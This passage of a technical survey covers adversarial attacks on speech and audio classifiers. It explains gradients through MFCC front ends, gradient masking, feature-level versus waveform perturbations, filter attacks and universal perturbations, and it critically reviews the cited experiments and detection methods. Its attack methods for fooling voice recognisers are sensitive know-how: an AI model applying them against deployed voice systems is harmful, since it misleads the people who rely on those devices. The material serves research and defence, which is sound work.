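∂P_t[k] / ∂x[160t + n] = 2 · w[n] · Re(X_t[k] · e^(2πikn/512)),

where Re stands for the real part of a complex number. To get the gradient for one sample, multiply this by ∂L/∂P_t[k] and add up the results over the 257 frequencies and the one or two frames that contain the sample. Pre-emphasis, if the front end uses it, adds one more linear step. The whole calculation takes roughly as long as computing the features.

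The last formula contains the complex number X_t[k], including its phase. The network never receives the phase, but the attacker can compute it from the recording. The attacker needs the phase because adding a tone in phase with one already in the recording raises the energy, while adding the same tone out of phase lowers it.

### Loud bands and quiet bands

The factor 1 / (E + η) has the largest effect on where an attack can do damage. Suppose that one mel band of a frame holds an energy of 100, another holds 0.01, and a perturbation adds 0.1 to both. (η is small enough to ignore here.)

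| | Loud band | Quiet band |
|---|---|---|
| Energy before | 100 | 0.01 |
| Energy after | 100.1 | 0.11 |
| Actual rise in log energy | 0.001 | 2.4 |
| Rise predicted from the derivative | 0.001 | 10 |

The same added energy moves the quiet feature 2,400 times as far as the loud one. The shift in the quiet band is larger than the 1.39 that doubling the recording's volume would cause.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the attacker's advantage, because an attacker adds a waveform, not an energy. For example, an attacker might add a tone of magnitude 0.316, whose energy is 0.1, to one frequency in each band, where the existing magnitude is 10 in the loud band and 0.1 in the quiet one. If the tone is in phase with the existing sound, the loud magnitude rises to 10.316 and its log energy by 0.06, while the quiet magnitude rises to 0.416 and its log energy by 2.85. The ratio of the two increases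 is now about 46. The sensitivity of the log energy to a small added tone is 2 / |X|, so it is inversely proportional to the amplitude of the existing sound, not to its energy.

A large shift in a feature fools the classifier only if the network relies on that feature, which depends on more than the front end.

The table also shows why a single gradient step can miss. In the quiet band, the derivative predicts a rise of 10, four times the actual rise, because the logarithm flattens as the energy grows. Carlini and Wagner found that FGSM could make DeepSpeech mistranscribe a recording but could not produce a chosen phrase. The loss fell quickly at first, then levelled off. They attribute this to the combined non-linearity of the MFCCs and the deep recurrent network, but they ran no experiment to separate the two. An attack with many small steps avoids much of the problem.

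### Where gradients fail

The derivation assumes that every step is smooth, which real front ends are not always.

One exception is complete digital silence, where X = 0 makes the derivative of the power zero, and so the whole gradient is zero however large 1 / η is. FGSM then leaves those samples unchanged, because the sign of zero is zero. Just above silence, the gradient can be very large. For a single tone, the slope of ln(|X|² + η) with respect to |X| is 2|X| / (|X|² + η), which has a maximum of 1 / √η. With η = 10⁻¹⁰, the maximum is 100,000, so a few nearly silent frames can dominate the gradient of the whole recording. Starting the attack from faint random noise moves the samples away from exact zero, and limiting the size of each step reduces the effect of the large gradients.

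Front ends that use magnitude instead of power have a further problem, because |X| has no derivative at zero. If the software computes the magnitude as a square root, it may multiply an infinite slope by zero there, which gives NaN (not a number) and can make the entire gradient unusable.

Other front ends replace every energy below some floor with the floor value. Kaldi, a widely used speech recognition toolkit, has a function for this in its mel filterbank code. The feature is constant below the floor, so its gradient there is zero. An attacker can still change the feature by adding enough energy to rise above the floor, but cannot learn this from the gradient. Adding a small constant η instead keeps the gradient nonzero at every energy except exact silence.

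Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so exact backpropagation through a front end that rounds its features would return zero. One such front end, in Google's open-source hardware and software project Open Se Cura, converts 16-bit samples to features stored as 8-bit whole numbers. The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator, which rounds normally when computing the output but ignores the rounding during backpropagation. Carlini and Wagner applied the same method to MP3 compression, a much more complicated operation. They treated its derivative as 1 and still produced adversarial examples that worked after compression, though with about 15 dB more distortion. They write that individual gradient steps were probably wrong but the errors averaged out.

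An attacker also has to round the finished perturbation to save it as a 16-bit file. For speech with a typical (root-mean-square) sample value of 1,000, a perturbation at −45 dB relative to the speech has a typical value of 5.6, about 20 times the typical rounding error of 0.29. For a very quiet recording with a typical value of 50, the perturbation is only as large as the rounding error, and rounding may destroy the attack. Carlini and Wagner recommend in their slides adding random noise while computing the perturbation, so that the attack does not depend on exact sample values.

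The most common difficulty is probably a front end written outside the training framework. When DeepSpeech moved its feature extraction to a C++ component in version 0.5, Carlini and Wagner's attack code stopped working with it. One user's account, in Lightrun's *[DeepSpeech >= 0.5.x] C++ MFCC implementation*, describes either writing the missing derivative for the C++ component or using a differentiable imitation, but the available imitations did not match the component's output. An imperfect imitation may still supply useful gradients, but the attacker has to test the finished recording on the real system. The attacker can also compute the features with the real front end and use the imitation only for the derivatives.

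### Hidden gradients and real robustness

All these difficulties affect the search for a perturbation but not which perturbations fool the classifier, because that depends only on the classifier's output for each recording. A front end without derivatives can therefore look robust under FGSM or PGD and still fail under an attack that needs no gradients.

Gong and Poellabauer successfully attacked a model with an unusable gradient, although the network caused the problem, not the front end. For a six-second recording of 96,000 samples, the gradient of their recurrent model was close to zero for the first 60,000, so a direct gradient attack would have changed little more than the end of the recording. They instead computed perturbations on a convolutional model whose early layers had the same design, then tested the altered recordings on the recurrent model. On the task of telling four speakers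 apart, the error rate rose from 29% to 44% for the convolutional model and from 31% to 62% for the recurrent one.

Later researchers still use gradient-free attacks, but for a different reason. *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization* (2018) argues that commercial speech-to-text systems rarely reveal their internals, so an attacker has no model to differentiate. Its evolutionary search raised the mean word error rate by 980% for DeepSpeech and by 368% for a Kaldi system. But it was much less precise than Carlini and Wagner's attack, and its targeted attacks missed the chosen phrase by at least one word on average.

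A front end removes a vulnerability only if it keeps F(x + v) close enough to F(x) that the network gives the same answer for every allowed perturbation v. Coarse rounding helps a little because it absorbs changes too small to cross a rounding boundary. It also sets the gradient to zero, which blocks gradient attacks without making the classifier more robust. An experiment that uses only gradient attacks cannot distinguish these two effects, and other defences that alter the preprocessing have the same problem. A fair test also attacks the classifier with a genetic algorithm or through a differentiable copy of the front end, using perturbations of the same loudness. If either attack succeeds where the plain gradient attack failed, the front end was only hiding the gradient.

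## What changes when the features are perturbed instead of the waveform?

A feature-level attack changes the spectrogram or the MFCCs directly, so it needs no gradients through the front end. It threatens a device with a microphone only if some recording has features close to the perturbed ones and still sounds like the original word.

### Tables that no recording produces

At the feature level, FGSM changes every cell of the table by the same amount ε and decides separately whether to raise or lower each one. The features of real recordings cannot vary that freely. For example, energy is never negative, so no value in a log-mel spectrogram can be below ln η, which is about −23 for η = 10⁻¹⁰. If the attack lowers a completely silent cell by 0.1, no recording could produce the resulting table.

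Neighbouring cells also depend on each other. A 20 ms Hamming window spreads a steady tone over about 200 Hz, and the three lowest mel filters of the example front end all lie below 200 Hz. A tone that raises one of these bands therefore tends to raise the others, whereas a feature-level attack can raise the middle band and lower the two around it. Cells also depend on each other over time, because adjacent frames share samples. *Robustness of Neural Architectures for Audio Event Detection* (2022), which concerns sound events rather than speech commands, describes a one-step attack that left scattered zero-valued cells in log-mel spectrograms, a pattern that real sounds would seldom produce.

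A full spectrogram has more values than the recording has samples, so almost any change to it, even a small one, produces a spectrogram that matches no recording. The 3,960 MFCCs are fewer than the samples, and a small enough change to them will often match some recording exactly. That recording may be much noisier than the small change in the features suggests, because changing overlapping bands in opposite directions takes a strong perturbation. For MFCCs, the open question is often how loud the matching perturbation would be, which a feature-level attack does not measure.

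### Rebuilding the sound

To turn a perturbed table into a recording, software runs the front end backward. *WaveGuard* (2021) describes the procedure for mel spectrograms, which it uses to disrupt attacks on speech-to-text systems. MFCCs need one more step at the start:

1. Fill in any missing cepstral coefficients, for example with zeros, and invert the cosine transform.
2. Undo the logarithm.
3. Estimate the energy at each of the 257 frequencies from the 40 mel bands, using an approximate inverse of the filterbank.
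4. Estimate the phases, for example with the Griffin-Lim algorithm.
5. Invert the Fourier transform and blend the overlapping frames.

The zeros used in step 1 smooth away the fine ripples that the dropped coefficients described. Step 3 cannot recover the detail within each band, so it blurs a voice's harmonics. Step 4 introduces phase errors, and step 5 averages out changes that are inconsistent between overlapping frames. *WaveGuard* reports that even the mel features of the rebuilt audio differ from those of the original.

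The classifier therefore does not receive F(x) + δ when someone plays the rebuilt recording. If R stands for the rebuilding procedure, its output is

g(F(R(F(x) + δ))).

A fair test also needs a control, g(F(R(F(x)))), in which the researcher rebuilds the recording from its unperturbed features. Any drop in accuracy from the original recordings to the control comes from the rebuilding, and only the further drop comes from the attack. Gong and Poellabauer attacked waveforms partly to avoid rebuilding, which changes the recording beyond the perturbation itself.

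An attacker who has the original recording can avoid much of this damage. To raise the log energy of a band by δ, the attacker can multiply the original complex values X_t[k] in that band by e^(δ/2), which is 1.13 for δ = 0.25. This keeps the original phases and most of the fine structure. The remaining errors occur where neighbouring bands or frames overlap and require different factors at the same frequency or sample.

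### From the network to the device

A successful feature-level attack is evidence only about the network. To show that a device is at risk, the researcher has to produce a recording, run it through the real front end and measure how loud the perturbation is.

A network's resistance to feature-level attacks extends to attacks on the waveform only if, after passing through the front end, every allowed waveform perturbation changes the features by no more than the network can withstand.

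Feature-level attacks are a direct threat in some systems. Under the ETSI standard, a phone computes the features and sends them to a server. Someone who can alter that transmission can submit a feature table that matches no recording, if the compressed format can represent it.

### Attacks on the MFCCs of spoken commands

In *Towards Robust Training of Neural Networks by Regularizing Adversarial Gradients*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2018) attacked a small convolutional network on the twelve-class task. They added every perturbation to the 40-dimensional MFCCs because these are the network's direct input. Besides FGSM, they used the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps, and an attack named C&W after Carlini and Wagner, which tries to make the highest-scoring wrong word score above the correct one.

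They also tested a defence that adds a penalty to the training loss. The penalty is the size of the gradient, with respect to the MFCCs, of

max_{i≠y} Z_i − Z_y,

where Z_i is the network's score for word i and y is the correct word. A small gradient means that a small change in the features cannot quickly close the gap between the correct word and its nearest rival. For comparison, they trained another network with an older penalty on the gradient of the ordinary loss.

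The table gives each network's accuracy in percent. The limit is the largest change the attack may make to any one coefficient.

| Attack | Limit | Ordinary training | Penalty on loss gradient | Penalty on score-gap gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.0 | 81.8 | 84.6 |
| FGSM | 0.25 | 17.0 | 27.6 | 55.2 |
| FGSM | 0.5 | 9.6 | 8.6 | 31.7 |
| FGSM | 0.75 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 16.5 |
| BIM | 0.25 | 11.5 | 20.8 | 48.6 |
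| BIM | 0.5 | 0.1 | 8.7 | 16.8 |
| BIM | 0.75 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 8.9 |
| C&W | 0.25 | 11.5 | 20.2 | 47.9 |
| C&W | 0.5 | 0.0 | 8.6 | 17.0 |
| C&W | 0.75 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 9.3 |

The ordinary network fails almost completely at the smallest limit. The new penalty helps considerably at that limit, but little of the benefit remains at a limit of 0.75. Several results for the defended networks are just above 8.3%, the accuracy of a classifier that gives the same answer for every clip, so they are poor evidence of robustness.

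The step size reported for the iterative attacks on speech looks wrong. According to the paper, these attacks took 8 steps of 0.002, which add up to a change of at most 0.016. That is far below even the smallest perturbation limit, yet the results differ sharply between limits of 0.25 and 0.5. The actual steps were probably larger, or the paper measures them in different units.

Yu and colleagues made some perturbations on the ordinary network and tested them on the network with the new penalty. At the limit of 0.75, the defended network's accuracy was between 31% and 37%, compared with 9% to 17% when the attacks used its own gradients. Perturbations from the ordinary network therefore did less damage, which suggests that the defended network's gradients were still useful to an attacker. If the penalty had only hidden those gradients, perturbations from the ordinary network might well have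 done more damage than attacks that used them.

None of this shows how the network responds to altered sound. The paper does not give the scale of its MFCCs, so the figures here assume that they follow the orthonormal formula and are not rescaled afterward. A change of 0.25 in all 40 coefficients of a frame then equals a root-mean-square change of 0.25 in the 40 log-mel bands, or about 1.1 dB. In the previous section's example, a little added energy raised a quiet band's log energy by 2.4. Noise that did the same to all 40 bands of a quiet frame would change C_t[0] by about 15, or 20 times the largest limit in the table.

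The penalty does not prevent this either. It shrinks the gradient with respect to the features, but the logarithm's factor 1 / (E + η) can still make the gradient with respect to the samples large wherever the recording is quiet.

### Sparse coding on three words

In *LCANets++*, Dibbo, Moore and colleagues (2023) tested another feature-level defence. They replaced convolutional layers with sparse coding layers, which represent their input with as few active units as they can. An LCANet has one such layer at the start, and an LCANet++ has several. They trained the networks on the MFCCs of only three words: "yes", "no" and "stop".

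Their FGSM and PGD attacks use gradients to perturb the MFCCs, and they report no attack optimised on the waveform. The accuracies below are in percent.

| Network | Clean | FGSM, ε = 0.01 | FGSM, ε = 0.03 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 86.6 | 43.9 | 1.7 | 38.2 | 2.5 |
| LCANet | 93.9 | 26.1 | 6.2 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| LCANet++ | 95.0 | 67.9 | 41.4 | 58.8 | 56.7 |

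LCANet++ looks much more robust than the other two, but the PGD result at ε = 0.03 is suspicious. PGD should find at least as many errors as FGSM under the same limit, yet it left 56.7% of the clips correctly classified, while FGSM left only 41.4%. PGD must have missed perturbations that cause errors, which can happen when a network's gradients are misleading. A gradient-free attack or a better-tuned PGD might well lower the accuracy further.

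The paper's black-box attack is too weak to test a defence, because it does no more damage than random noise. The attacker queries the target, trains a substitute model on the answers and computes perturbations on the substitute. At ε = 0.05, these perturbations lowered the ordinary network's accuracy from 86.6% to 86.0% and LCANet++'s from 95.0% to 90.5%. Gaussian noise on the MFCCs, also at 0.05, lowered them to 85.6% and 90.0%.

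The only experiment that altered the waveform added background noise, which was not optimised to cause errors. At an SNR of 15 dB, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 69.2% for the ordinary network and from 96.2% to 76.8% for LCANet++.

The values of ε are also hard to compare across papers. Dibbo and colleagues halved the ordinary network's accuracy with an ε of 0.01, while Yu and colleagues started at 0.25. Their coefficients may have different scales, and neither paper gives the formula.

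### From a perturbed spectrogram to a playable file

In *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019) included the missing step of converting perturbed features back into sound. Their networks classified 30-second music clips into ten genres, one using spectrograms and another using the waveform. The team perturbed the spectrograms to fool the first network, rebuilt the audio and tested it on the second.

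On mel spectrograms, BIM lowered the first network's accuracy from 81.87% to 12.09%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The abstract also reports a drop for the waveform network from 78.29% to 27.91%, which invites the question of how much damage the rebuilding did on its own. The answer is none that the experiment could detect:

| Audio given to the waveform network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original recordings | 77.99% |
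| Rebuilt without a perturbation | 78.29% |
| Rebuilt after FGSM | 27.91% |
| Rebuilt after BIM | 33.35% |

The abstract gives 78.29% as the accuracy on original audio, but that figure is for the rebuilt control. Accuracy on the true originals differs by 0.3 percentage points, which is less than the variation between test runs, so the whole drop of about 50 points comes from the perturbation.

The rebuilding did so little damage because Koerich and colleagues kept the phases of the original recordings. They also used ordinary spectrograms, not the mel spectrograms behind the 81.87% figure. With these, the first network fell from 75.84% to 11.58% under BIM. When they rebuilt unperturbed audio from mel spectrograms with the Griffin-Lim algorithm, its SNR was only 8.7 dB, and they judged it too noisy to test. The experiment therefore supports attacks that edit a full spectrogram and reuse its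 phases, but it did not test attacks that rebuild audio from mel bands or MFCCs.

The experiment also cannot show how much of the attack the conversion to audio removed. BIM did more damage than FGSM on the spectrograms but less on the rebuilt audio. The conversion may not explain this reversal, because the audio went to a different network and the BIM perturbations were quieter, with an SNR of 20.2 dB compared with 14.6 dB for FGSM. To isolate the effect of the conversion, Koerich and colleagues would have needed to test the first network on new spectrograms computed from the rebuilt audio.

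Both perturbations were loud compared with waveform attacks such as Hwang's, at 45 dB. In a test with four listeners, people on average noticed a difference between the original and adversarial clips in every pair, and most described a slight background noise. Koerich and colleagues chose to attack spectrograms partly because they expected waveform attacks to take much longer to compute. A year later, *End-to-end adversarial white box attacks on music instrument classification* (2020) optimised perturbations directly on the waveform. It reports accuracy close to random guessing with almost imperceptible noise, so an attacker with access to the model does not need to perturb the spectrogram.

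### One gain for each frequency band

A feature-level perturbation can also imitate something that happens to real sound. Microphones and rooms strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, built an attack on this idea. They multiply each mel band by one number, the gain, and keep it constant for the whole clip:

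x′_{i,j} = h_i · x_{i,j},

where i is the band and j the time frame. A gain of 1 leaves the band unchanged, and every gain has to stay between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The attacker controls only 128 numbers for one of the two models and 64 for the other, and cannot change individual frames.

The attack adapts PGD to these gains. It starts with every gain at 1 and repeats the update

h_i ← clip(h_i + α · sign(Σ_j ∂L/∂x′_{i,j})),

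where α is the step size and "clip" returns the gain to the allowed range. The sum adds up the gradients of all the frames in a band, because they share one gain. The search ends when the classifier makes an error or the steps run out.

The printed formula is not the exact gradient with respect to the gain. By the chain rule, that gradient is Σ_j x_{i,j} · ∂L/∂x′_{i,j}, which weights each frame's derivative by its spectrogram value. Omitting this weight can reverse the sign of the sum when the derivatives within a band have different signs, so the attack may miss some filters that an exact version would find.

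Dettmer and colleagues attacked PaSST, a transformer that receives 128 mel bands, and CNN14, a convolutional network that receives 64. Both started from weights pretrained on AudioSet, a large collection of labelled sounds. They trained five models of each architecture on each of three datasets: the 35 words of Speech Commands, the environmental sounds of ESC-50 and the musical notes of NSynth. Training already included random volume changes and SpecAugment, which masks parts of the spectrogram.

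Accuracy fell clearly on all three datasets, even at small values of ε. Dettmer and colleagues plot the accuracies as curves and give no table of values. They also compared the attack with a random search over the same range of gains. On Speech Commands, the gradient-based attack found significantly more errors for both models. CNN14 on NSynth was the only combination of model and dataset where the attack had no significant advantage.

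At ε = 1, the best attack is to set every gain to zero, which erases the input. Neither method found this filter reliably. Dettmer and colleagues suggest that no general trend in the loss leads the search towards it. The missing factor in the update may also contribute. Stronger attacks could therefore lower the accuracy below what the curves show.

### Training on filtered examples

Dettmer and colleagues then tried adversarial training, which means attacking the model during training and teaching it the correct answers for the attacked clips. They trained PaSST on each dataset with ten values of ε, from 0.1 to 1.0. Even training with a very small ε made the models much more accurate under the filter attack. Their accuracy still declined when the attack used a larger ε than the training had.

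Training with a large ε slightly lowered accuracy on clean recordings. The bigger drawback was that training took up to ten times as long on Speech Commands and NSynth, because the software had to run an attack on every batch of examples. The tests used the same filter attack as the training, so they don't measure resistance to additive noise or to a different search for filters.

It is also unclear how closely these filters resemble real equipment. Neighbouring mel bands overlap, so a recording cannot always reproduce 128 independent gains exactly, and an adversarial filter can be less smooth than a microphone's response usually is. Dettmer and colleagues provide sound samples and describe the changes as hard to notice at small ε, but they did not run a listening test. They suggest restricting future attacks to filters modelled on particular devices or rooms.

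### What the logarithm does to a constant gain

The paper does not specify whether the gain multiplies the energies before or after the logarithm. It explains that multiplying the spectrogram is equivalent to convolving the waveform, which is consistent with applying the gain to energies or magnitudes before the logarithm but does not establish what the software does. The order determines whether the attack is a filter and whether ordinary normalisation would stop it.

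The following is a derivation, not an experimental finding. Suppose that the gain multiplies the linear energy, so that E′_t[m] = h_m · E_t[m]. If E_t[m] is much larger than η, the log-mel feature becomes

Y′_t[m] = ln(h_m · E_t[m] + η) ≈ Y_t[m] + ln h_m.

The same offset, ln h_m, appears in every frame. It therefore also appears in the band's mean over the recording:

μ′_m ≈ μ_m + ln h_m.

Subtracting the mean then gives

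Y′_t[m] − μ′_m ≈ Y_t[m] − μ_m,

and the filter disappears. The cosine transform is linear, so the same holds for MFCCs: the filter adds the same offset to a given coefficient in every frame, and cepstral mean normalisation removes it.

If the gain multiplies the logarithm itself, then Y′ = h · Y. Ignoring η, this means E′ = E^h, so the change depends on how loud each frame is, unlike with a fixed filter. With h = 0.9, an energy of 0.01 rises by 2 dB and an energy of 0.0001 rises by 4 dB. Subtracting the mean leaves h · (Y − μ), which does not remove the attack, but also dividing by the band's standard deviation cancels any positive h.

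PaSST's usual front end appears to do neither. A copy of it in bacpipe, a package of audio feature extractors, computes (ln(E + 10⁻⁵) + 4.5) / 5, with the same constants for every recording. A gain of 0.5 on the linear energy lowers the final feature by about 0.14 in every frame, and the formula does not correct this shift. If Dettmer and colleagues used the same front end, normalising each recording separately might have blocked much of their attack without the drawbacks of adversarial training. They did not test this, and on one-second clips such normalisation also removes information about the word.

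The protection would have limits even if the gain does multiply linear energy. A gain close to zero pushes the energy down to η, and normalisation cannot restore what was lost. A filter that changes over time doesn't produce a constant offset, so subtracting the mean does not remove its effect. O'Reilly, Awasthi and colleagues (2021) used such a filter against speaker verification, which checks a person's identity by voice. According to their project page, they apply the filter to the frames of the recording itself, so the output is audio, and they carried out the attack over the air.

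## What does a waveform perturbation look like after feature extraction?

A feature-level attack can add any change δ to the MFCCs. A waveform attack can only produce changes of the form

δ = F(x + v) − F(x),

and because F is not linear, the same perturbation v produces a different δ for every recording x. Vadillo and colleagues measured these changes on a twelve-class keyword spotter with an accuracy of 85.52%. It combines the small convolutional network that many attack papers target with the example front end described earlier, which produces 99 frames of 40 MFCCs. They wanted to know why universal perturbations push most recordings towards the same wrong word.

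### Building a universal perturbation

Their end-to-end attack uses 1,200 training clips, 100 from each class:

1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take the next clip x, and skip it if v already changes its predicted word.
3. Otherwise run DeepFool on x + v to find a small addition Δ that changes the prediction.
4. Compute v + Δ. If its l2 norm exceeds 0.1, scale it down to 0.1.
5. Measure the fooling rate of the result on all the training clips, and keep the new v only if the rate has risen.

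The algorithm stops when v fools 90% of the training clips or after five passes through them.

The original version, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed for images, keeps every addition. When Vadillo and Santana tried it on speech commands, the fooling rate was highly unstable, probably because an addition that fools one clip can undo the effect on others, so they added the check in step 5.

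Ten runs of the algorithm gave ten perturbations. On test clips that the network had classified correctly, their fooling rates ranged from 30.13% to 46.34%, with a mean of 37.94%. A perturbation made for a single word can have a much higher fooling rate. In their earlier study, Vadillo and Santana made one for "no" that reached 83.8% on unseen recordings of that word.

### Why most errors are "left" or "unknown"

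For nine of the ten perturbations, at least 95% of the misclassified clips were classified as "left" or "unknown". For the tenth, 92% were classified as "up". Vadillo and colleagues call the classes that attract most of the errors dominant. The algorithm doesn't favour any class, because DeepFool moves each clip towards whichever boundary seems nearest.

They then stopped the algorithm from moving clips towards "left", and "unknown" became the main wrong answer for nine of ten new perturbations. When they excluded both classes, the main wrong answer was "up" in seven runs, "right" in two and "go" in one. The mean fooling rate fell to 34.90% with one class excluded and 33.75% with two.

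A dominant class limits the attack, because a perturbation that pushes clips towards "left" hardly ever fools recordings of "left". When Vadillo and Santana made one perturbation for both "yes" and "left", it fooled 71.3% of the "yes" clips and none of the "left" clips. The word "left" is not especially robust otherwise, since a perturbation made only for "left" fooled 49.7% of its recordings.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that dominant classes occupy a larger region of the input space. To test this, Vadillo and colleagues classified a million random waveforms, with every sample drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The network labelled all of them "silence", which was never a dominant class. This is weak evidence against the suggestion, because the waveforms are all very loud hiss with nearly the same MFCCs, and the test shows little about the regions around recorded speech.

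When given the perturbation without any speech, the network assigned it to the dominant class with high confidence. This confidence tended to rise with the fooling rate as the algorithm ran (the average correlation was 0.79 in the first pass).

Vadillo and colleagues then optimised perturbations, without using any recordings, so that the network would classify the perturbation alone as a chosen class. With the same limit on the norm, perturbations for "left" fooled 32.57% of the test clips on average and those for "unknown" 30.31%, compared with 16.91% for "yes". For every chosen class, between 83% and 96% of the misclassified clips were assigned to that class. A faint signal that the network classifies as "left" can therefore override a much louder recording of another word, and it achieves most of the full algorithm's fooling rate.

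### Singular value decomposition

Vadillo and colleagues tested whether perturbations for different recordings have anything in common by using singular value decomposition, which finds shared directions in a set of vectors.

Scale every perturbation to length 1 and call the results u₁, …, u_n. The first singular vector s₁ is the unit vector that maximises

Σ (u_i · s)²,

which makes it the direction along which the perturbations point most strongly, with either sign. The square root of this maximum is the first singular value. The second singular vector maximises the same sum among all directions at right angles to the first, and so on. If all n perturbations were identical, the first singular value would be √n and the rest zero. If they were all at right angles to each other, every singular value would be 1. A steep fall in the singular values therefore means that a few directions describe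 most of the collection.

They used DeepFool to make a separate perturbation for each of many recordings, then expressed each perturbation as a waveform, a change in the spectrogram and a change in the MFCCs. They did the same with random noise for comparison. They fitted an exponential curve to each series of singular values, and the table gives the curve's decay rate. A rate below 1 means the singular values fall in a nearly straight line, and a higher rate means they fall more steeply.

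| Form of the perturbation | Made with DeepFool | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| Change in the spectrogram | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Change in the MFCCs | 7.6 | about 1,000 |

The perturbations have little in common as waveforms. The plots in the preprint by Vadillo and colleagues show about 2,000 singular values, roughly between 0.6 and 1.6. A standard result on random matrices gives a range of about 0.65 to 1.35 for 2,000 unrelated directions in 16,000 dimensions, so the perturbations are only slightly more alike than they would be by chance. But most of the change in the MFCCs lies in fewer than about 150 of the 3,960 possible directions.

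The front end causes this concentration. Random points drawn directly in MFCC space gave an almost straight line, so the size of the table cannot explain the concentration.

A likely reason, which the study did not test, is that the front end makes different noises look alike. White noise adds about the same energy at every frequency and in every frame. The front end discards phase and pools frequencies into bands, which removes most of the differences between one white noise and another. Each noise mainly raises the values in the quiet parts of the table, which in Speech Commands are usually before and after the word.

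Random noise shows the steepest fall, even though it is not designed to fool a classifier. A steep fall therefore does not indicate vulnerability, a concern Vadillo and colleagues raise themselves.

### The directions that fool the network

What separates adversarial perturbations from noise is which directions they share. Vadillo and colleagues took the first N singular vectors and mixed them at random,

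δ = c · (Σ a_k s_k) / ‖Σ a_k s_k‖₂,

where each weight a_k is a random number between 0 and 1 and c sets the length of the result. They added these mixtures to the MFCCs of the test clips, and also tried each singular vector on its own. The table gives the results at a length of 100.

| | Directions from DeepFool perturbations | Directions from random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Average fooling rate of mixtures, N up to 100 | about 48% | 17% |
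| Average fooling rate of the first 50 vectors, used singly | 56.3% | 18.7% |
| Share of those 50 for which "left" and "unknown" make up over half the errors | 84% | 32% |

The fooling rate of the adversarial mixtures drops to about 18% with N = 500. The later directions hardly affect the network, and because the mixture's length is fixed, including them reduces the contribution of the leading ones.

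These mixtures fool the network almost three times as often as mixtures taken from noise, even though none was optimised for any recording. The network is therefore weak in the same directions for many recordings, and most of those directions lead to the dominant classes. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (2019) found a similar contrast on waveforms, where its universal perturbation for a speech-to-text system succeeded on 65% of recordings, far more than random noise with the same peak level.

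The mixtures change the MFCCs directly, so the 48% is not a success rate for attacks that can be played as sound. The ten universal perturbations moved the MFCCs by a similar distance as real sound and fooled 38%.

The comparison with noise is also flawed, because the noise always had an l2 norm of 0.1 on the waveform while the DeepFool perturbations kept their original sizes. The logarithm affects faint and loud additions differently, so some of the difference between the two sets of directions may come from loudness. Noise matched to each DeepFool perturbation in level and spectrum would have been a better control.

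### From 0.1 to 100

The universal perturbations have an l2 norm of at most 0.1 on the waveform, and the median change they cause in the MFCCs has a norm of about 100. The two norms have different units, so the thousandfold difference between them does not measure amplification.

A norm of 0.1 spread over 16,000 samples is a root-mean-square value of

0.1 / √16,000 ≈ 0.0008,

on a scale where full amplitude is 1. In a 16-bit file this is about 26 steps out of 32,768. A norm of 100 spread over 3,960 coefficients is

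100 / √3,960 ≈ 1.6

per coefficient. The 0.0008 is an amplitude, while the 1.6 comes from logarithms of energy. If the software stored the samples as whole numbers up to 32,768, the same perturbation would have a waveform norm of about 3,277, and the MFCCs would still change by about 100. The apparent amplification would then be a thirtyfold reduction.

A comparison within the MFCCs avoids this problem. Doubling the volume of a clip adds 1.39 to every log-mel value. If the cosine transform is orthonormal and keeps all 40 coefficients, this changes the MFCCs by

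1.39 · √3,960 ≈ 87.

The faint perturbation therefore moves the features slightly further than doubling the volume does. To double the volume, one would have to add a signal as loud as the recording itself. For speech with a root-mean-square level of 0.05, that signal would be about 60 times stronger than the perturbation. (The paper does not give its scale factors, so the 87 is only a guide. Part of the software comes from Carlini and Wagner's code, which rescales the coefficients.)

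Most of this movement must come from quiet parts of the recording, where the logarithm exaggerates small additions. But a large movement does not guarantee an error. The "silence" clips are the quietest in the dataset, so their features probably move the furthest, yet the ten perturbations succeeded on only 11% to 18% of them. Adding faint noise to background noise still produces background noise, and the network seems to classify it as such.

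### What one small network can establish

Vadillo and colleagues trained one network with one front end, so their results show that a keyword spotter can have weak directions common to many recordings, but not that every keyword spotter has them. The earlier study by Vadillo and Santana isn't independent confirmation. The two papers report identical accuracy on each of the twelve classes, so Vadillo and Santana almost certainly attacked the same network, although they also tried the perturbations on a second model.

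The concentration of the changes is the result most likely to hold elsewhere. Random noise also produces it, and the effect of noise on the MFCCs does not depend on the network. It should also hold for the log-mel features that newer models use, because converting them to MFCCs is a rotation if the front end keeps all 40 coefficients and does not rescale them, and a rotation leaves all singular values unchanged.

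The dominant classes and the weak directions depend on the trained weights. Retraining the same design from a different random start might make another word dominant, but nobody has reported testing this. Larger and more accurate networks might share fewer weak directions, or different ones. Repeating the analysis on a modern log-mel model would require no new method.

### Where the energy falls in frequency and time

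The singular vectors are tables of MFCCs, and the study does not convert them into frequencies. Other researchers have examined which frequencies contain the perturbations' energy, mostly in systems that do more than recognise single commands.

*On the Detection of Adaptive Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems* (2022) shows an attack on speaker verification whose perturbation is spread evenly over time and frequency, much like white noise. The perturbation stands out at high frequencies because speech is weak there.

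In *Leveraging Domain Features for Detecting Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Speech Recognition*, Nielsen and Tan (2022) used this to train small networks to tell clean audio from adversarial audio. The networks took either ordinary MFCCs or a version with the mel filters in reverse order, so that the narrow filters cover the high frequencies. The adversarial audio came from Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech and from the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues on a keyword spotter. The scores below are the probability that the detector rates a random adversarial excerpt as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance.

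| Trained on attacks against | Tested on attacks against | MFCCs | Reversed filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech | DeepSpeech | 0.941 | 0.980 |
| DeepSpeech | Keyword spotter | 0.576 | 0.946 |
| Keyword spotter | DeepSpeech | 0.527 | 0.672 |
| Keyword spotter | Keyword spotter | 0.983 | 0.991 |

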